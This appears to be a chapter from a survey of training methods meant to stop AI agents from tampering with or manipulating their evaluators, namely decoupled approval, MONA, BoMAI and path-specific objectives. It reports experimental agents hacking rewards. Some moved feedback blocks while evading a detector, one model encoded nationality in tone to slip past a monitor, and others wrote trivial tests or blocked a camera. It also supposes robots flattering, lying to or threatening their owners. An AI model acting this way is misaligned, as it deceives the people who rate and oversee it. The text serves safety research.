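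This proves less than it seems to, because a designer who could write down the right behaviour would not need to train an agent. A useful rule would have to recognize success by any route, even one nobody had thought of, and also recognize fakes. In the example, attempts to find a diamond succeed at random a quarter of the time, so no fixed sequence of actions guarantees one, and the rule would still have to judge success from the pictures. A human evaluator would also need a record short enough to read. Wen's raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and a robot's complete history would run to thousands of actions an hour.

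Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent itself believes about the world. An agent that can plan has to keep track of the state of the world, so an agent that has taped a drawing over the lens still knows that its basket is empty. If the reward depends on the number of diamonds the agent believes it has, the drawing doesn't increase it. For the household robot, this would even improve on an honest rating, because the reward would count crumbs under the fridge that the robot may well know about but the owner can't see from the kitchen door.

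However, the rule that assigns the reward has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent's internal model stores 90% confidence that the basket holds a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Applied to the later version, a rule written for the first would reward the opposite of what it should. The agent could also exploit belief states that the rule misinterprets. As with the reward function, an agent that plans for changes to its model may try to keep the model as it is, whereas one that ignores such changes has no reason to interfere. Everitt and Hutter argue that if the agent ignores them, the encoding of its beliefs stays stable and people could in principle learn to read it. Learning to read the encoding in a large neural network is a research problem in its own right.

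The agent's beliefs must also include the relevant facts, which it can learn only from its observations and actions. An agent trained only to predict what it will see next has no reason to keep track of diamonds that will never affect what it sees. The design works on Everitt and Hutter's board because the agent sees clearly at the start and can clear its lens later, so remembering where the real diamonds are improves its predictions.

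Everitt and Hutter argue that the agent would not be tempted to tamper with its beliefs, because it chooses between plans using the beliefs it has now. It could damage its memory so that it comes to think its basket is full, as someone might enter Nozick's experience machine. But it predicts that this would leave the basket empty and its future self mistaken, and it scores the plan by the empty basket. An agent designed to value its future beliefs for their own sake would be tempted.

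In practice, programs that learn by planning inside a model often find plans that score very well in the model but fail in the world. Everitt and Hutter attribute this to the part of the program that searches for plans, which exploits the model, rather than to the program as a whole. They expect the problem to be fairly harmless, since an agent with wrong predictions tends to be ineffective.

They also restrict the argument to agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and say that the question may be subtler for other agents. This matters because most of the language models that misled raters were trained by adjusting their weights directly. Such a model has no separate list of predicted outcomes that designers could score with the current rule or the model's current beliefs.

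## Limiting how far ahead the agent plans and which actions are rated

Developers who train a model's weights on human approval can still choose which ratings training uses and how much credit an action gets for later rewards. Both choices let them make it harder for the model to earn approval by influencing the person who gives it.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

In ordinary training the owner rates what the robot has just done, so an action that changes her mood also changes its own rating. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, broke this link by having the agent choose two actions at each step:

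1. In state s, the agent draws an action a and, independently, a second action k from the same policy.
2. It carries out a.
3. The evaluator rates k, and the rating reaches the agent through a channel that a may have corrupted.
4. The training procedure makes k more or less likely, depending on the rating.

The evaluator's approval score for an action reflects the long-term consequences they expect from it as well as its immediate result. The agent can therefore be trained myopically, to maximize only its approval at the current step.

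In the paper's model of corruption, the agent receives

d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ(s, k) is the evaluator's true approval of k and c(s′) is an offset that depends on the state s′ to which the agent's real action led. The offset can be large, but it has to be the same whichever action the evaluator is rating.

Suppose the owner would rate cleaning 1 and lighting a scented candle 0, but the candle puts her in such a good mood that she adds 3 to any rating. An ordinary learner gets 3 for the candle and 1 for cleaning, so it learns to light candles. Now suppose a decoupled learner lights the candle half the time. When she rates cleaning, it receives 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on average, and when she rates the candle, it receives 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Her good mood raises both averages equally, so cleaning stays ahead by 1 and the learner becomes more likely to clean.

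The proof uses the policy-gradient formula that Turner discussed, with the rated action k in place of the action taken. The offset contributes

E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] = 0

to the average change in the weights. The two expectations separate because the agent draws a and k independently. The second is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so an equal bonus for every action pushes the policy in no direction on average.

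Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of each action's rating. The agent asks for ratings of the actions it favours more often, so inflated ratings would mainly affect the estimates for those actions. They corrected for this by giving more weight to ratings of actions the agent seldom asks about. Without the correction, the algorithm can settle on tampering.

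### Apples and movable blocks

The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores each rating as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the next rating, while moving the other corrupts all later ratings.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each and can stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10. The large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

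| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with rewards the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

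The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from accidental collisions. The better decoupled agent tampered no more often than that.

Myopia prevented much of the tampering. An agent that sought only immediate approval tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but did not go looking for them. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn that the relative importance of the two may differ elsewhere, because a person in the reward channel may be within the agent's reach at every step.

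Penalties alone are a weak defence. The detector flagged 98% of an earlier tampering agent's episodes, but the agent trained against it learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The approval scores in this experiment came from a network that had learned the task with untouched rewards, not from people. The agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, and human raters could score only a tiny fraction of that. Uesato and colleagues point out that related methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so far fewer ratings may be enough, but they did not show this for decoupled approval.

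### When the same influence does not raise every rating

The assumption that manipulation shifts the ratings of all actions equally fits an evaluator's good mood better than it fits persuasion. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises its own ratings in particular, and they think their assumption is too strong for many real settings.

In the candle example, suppose the scent makes the owner add 3 only when she is rating candles. If the robot lights one with probability q, the candle's average rating is 3q and cleaning's is still 1, so the robot learns to light candles more often once q exceeds one third. A robot that rarely lights candles would learn to light even fewer. This fits the researchers' suspicion that decoupling can work under weaker assumptions if self-aggrandizing actions are rare. However, if the owner's new love of candles lasts for weeks, she will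 rate them at 3 no matter what the robot has just done, and decoupling gives no protection.

The method also assumes that the evaluator can accurately judge an action that never happened. If a household robot was washing dishes, for example, she would have to say how good it would have been for it to vacuum the nursery instead. The difficulty is more basic for a chatbot, because the reply being rated can itself mislead the evaluator. Drawing a second reply to rate protects the rating only from the effects of the first.

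### Optimizing one step at a time

Some ways of manipulating an evaluator take several steps, and no single step looks bad enough to attract a low rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy in which at least two steps were necessary for the high return and neither was sufficient alone. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives each action credit only for

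r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The training procedure never passes later rewards back to earlier actions. The agent can still learn to do useful preparation, but only preparation whose value the overseer can see in advance.

Suppose the robot could spend Monday showing its owner pictures of filthy kitchens so that she lowers her standards for the rest of the week. She sees no use in the pictures and rates that day 0.2, whereas she would rate an ordinary day's cleaning 0.6. With her lower standards, she would rate each day from Tuesday to Friday 1. Showing the pictures gives a five-day total of 0.2 + 4 = 4.2, compared with 5 × 0.6 = 3 for honest work, so ordinary training favours it. Under MONA, the robot compares only the two possible ratings for Monday, 0.2 and 0.6, so it cleans.

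But if a compliment on Monday raises Monday's own rating from 0.6 to 0.7, MONA still rewards the compliment. The same is true of a false report that the owner believes at once.

Farquhar and colleagues make this precise with the causal influence diagrams described earlier. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the resulting state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. They note that the agent can therefore still gain by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

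Much training on human ratings already works this way, since a rater usually judges one reply at a time. The models that learned to mislead readers with a single persuasive argument would have had the same incentive under MONA.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how they credited actions for later rewards.

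In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing those tests. Another model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not that the tests covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. For example, if the task is to recognize isosceles triangles and every test uses one, a program that always answers "yes" passes. The model's observed reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less observed reward but wrote better programs.

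This is the closest of the three to the problem of a manipulated evaluator, because the agent's first step shapes the standard used to judge its second. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

In another environment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, so that the same finances sounded worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

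The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid the information. The monitor therefore does not explain why the model hid its reasoning. The researchers suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. The reward for accurate decisions does explain why the hidden information was worth passing on.

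The last environment is Camera Dropbox, a small gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. An agent that optimized one step at a time did the task as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, there was still a horizon at which it did the task well without blocking the camera. MONA also trained an agent that started out blocking the camera to stop.

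The researchers designed these small environments to tempt an agent into multi-step hacking, and two last only two steps. They show that the effect is real in such settings, but give little evidence of how useful a MONA agent would be on a project that takes weeks.

### Why the overseer must forecast rather than wait and see

The overseer has to judge a plan by whether it seems good, without evidence of what it achieved. In the loan environment, the researchers tried basing approval on outcomes instead. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the result became the approval for the summary. The summarizer quickly learned to hide nationality in its tone again, because the frozen copy responded to it.

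Delegating the forecast can cause the same problem. If the overseer used a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But a reward based on how satisfied a user is weeks later also favours influence that takes weeks to work. Whether such a reward is worthwhile depends on whether quick deception or slow manipulation is the greater danger. For current chatbots, which can already mislead a rater in one message, it is reasonable to worry more about quick deception.

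There is little independent evidence on how to build the approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the published code and replaced the ideal approval with learned models, which are closer to what developers would have in practice. According to the original researchers' released data, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes after ordinary training and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the data without repeating the full training. In his own runs with the best learned approval, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

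That agent had trained for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has had little chance to learn to cheat, so the zero is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath himself attributes the result to insufficient training.

### What short-sightedness costs

A myopic agent can learn a long plan only if its overseer recognizes the plan as promising. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous AlphaGo move that expert Go players first took for a blunder. An agent trained on the experts' forecasts would probably never have learned to play it. In Go, this restriction only makes the agent weaker, because the rules define winning exactly. In a company or a household, people score the plan, so a baffling plan that earns high reward may be brilliant or may have fooled them.

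The loss need not reduce the agent to copying people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that perfect MONA training does at least as well as an expert in every state if the approval equals the return the expert would get by taking over after the agent's action. The agent compares all available actions at each step, whereas an imitator repeats the expert's choice.

Designers can also let the agent look ahead a few steps, but a longer horizon does not always improve results. In one constructed example, an agent that considers one step happens to take the best path and earns 91, while an agent that considers two steps earns −91. A short-sighted agent can likewise take the first step of a manipulation that increases its reward later by chance, although nothing in its training would lead it to search for one. A model may also retain manipulative behavior from earlier training.

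If one "step" is an hour-long conversation, the agent can prepare and exploit its evaluator within that step, and MONA will reward it for both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct. They would reserve it for agents too capable to supervise that way, or for cases where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable. However, a developer who cannot see such failures may see no reason to accept a weaker product to prevent them.

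### An agent in a sealed room

MONA limits what training rewards, but an agent that reasons about its situation could still conclude that control over its evaluator would be useful. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents a design for an agent that would learn that such control has no effect on its reward.

The agent, a variant of AIXI called BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximizes only the reward of the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The agent cannot affect the outside world until then, so taking over the world or the operator's bank account would come too late to increase its reward for that episode. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "unambitious".

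The agent learns partly from a human mentor other than the operator. It decides at random whether the mentor will choose the actions for an episode, and this is more likely the more it expects to learn. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it eventually has little left to learn and relies on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor would, provided that its hypotheses include the true description of its environment and of the mentor's behaviour.

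The safety result needs a further assumption, because the room does not guarantee that the agent models it correctly. Two models might predict everything that happens during episodes equally well, even though one wrongly implies that outside events also affect reward. An agent that believed the wrong model might try to influence the outside world through the operator. BoMAI therefore gives less initial weight to models that need more memory. The assumption is roughly that a model in which outside events affect reward needs more memory than the true model, because it has to represent those events as well as the room. If this holds and the memory penalty is strong enough, the agent eventually settles on a model in which influencing the outside world earns it no reward.

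The assumption is plausible for a simple room. It is less obviously true when the operator brings in knowledge of the outside world, because the shortest accurate model of her might include much of that world anyway. Cohen and colleagues looked for empirical support, but nobody can run the agent itself, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The guarantee also concerns what the agent eventually believes, so it does not cover every early episode.

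Within the episode, the agent can still manipulate the operator by flattering her, lying to her or bluffing about what it will do when the door opens, and a higher rating it gets this way counts in full. The later argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of reward still applies inside the room. The design limits what the agent could gain by acting outside the room.

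### Removing credit for one kind of influence

Path-specific objectives let an agent plan far ahead but give it no credit for results it gets by changing a protected part of the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt split the state into an ordinary part, S, and a "delicate" part, Z, such as a person's preferences. The agent scores a plan by the reward it would earn if S responded to its actions but Z developed as if the agent had taken some default action.

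In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates the value of pushing as if the person were still on the path, so the short way appears blocked and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, since it no longer needs to move the person to reach its goal. It does not object to the person being in the river, because removing an agent's incentive to harm someone does not make it care about them.

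Like the counterfactual feedback described in the previous section, this approach requires an estimate of how the person would have developed without the agent's influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how people normally change, or holding the person's state fixed. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effect, so every estimate relies on further assumptions. Decoupled approval is a special case in which the delicate part is the mechanism that produces the rating.

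The researchers also tested the idea on a simulated recommender whose users grew fonder of whatever it showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. None of them stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Accurate recommendations by themselves narrow users' tastes in this simulation, so removing the incentive to change those tastes was not enough to keep them the same.

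### Comparing the costs and the gaps

| Method | Influence that no longer pays | Influence that can still pay | Main cost in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | Actions that raise all ratings equally | Actions that raise their own rating, and misleading content in what the evaluator rates | Evaluators must judge actions that did not happen |
| MONA | Preparing the evaluator over several steps | Any manipulation that works within one step | The agent misses good plans that the overseer cannot foresee |
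| Unambitious agent | Gaining power outside the room | Deceiving or pressuring the operator during the episode | The operator must judge everything inside the room, and no computer can run the agent |
| Path-specific objectives | Changing whatever the designers protect | Changing anything they left out, and side effects | Designers must predict how people would have developed |

The methods differ in how they handle a robot that could threaten its owner's vinyl records to win her approval. If fear makes her approve of everything, decoupled approval gives the robot no reason to threaten her. MONA discourages the robot from spending a week quietly preparing to seize the records, but if it already holds them and she rates each message after reading it, a threat that works immediately can still earn a high rating. Path-specific objectives would discount the effect of her fear if the designers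 had thought to protect her state of mind. Locking the robot in a room with her might keep the records safe, but it could still threaten them by claiming to have an accomplice outside.

The methods can also support one another. Uesato and colleagues explain the idea behind decoupling with the example of rating a proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the rater saw only a neutral description of the action, a threat could not affect its own rating. Adding MONA would remove credit for earlier actions that made the rater more receptive. The description would still have to be accurate, and if the agent writes it, the rater is again judging a single message from the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect deception in a single step to be easier to catch than a long plan, but readers given three minutes to judge an argument often missed such deception.
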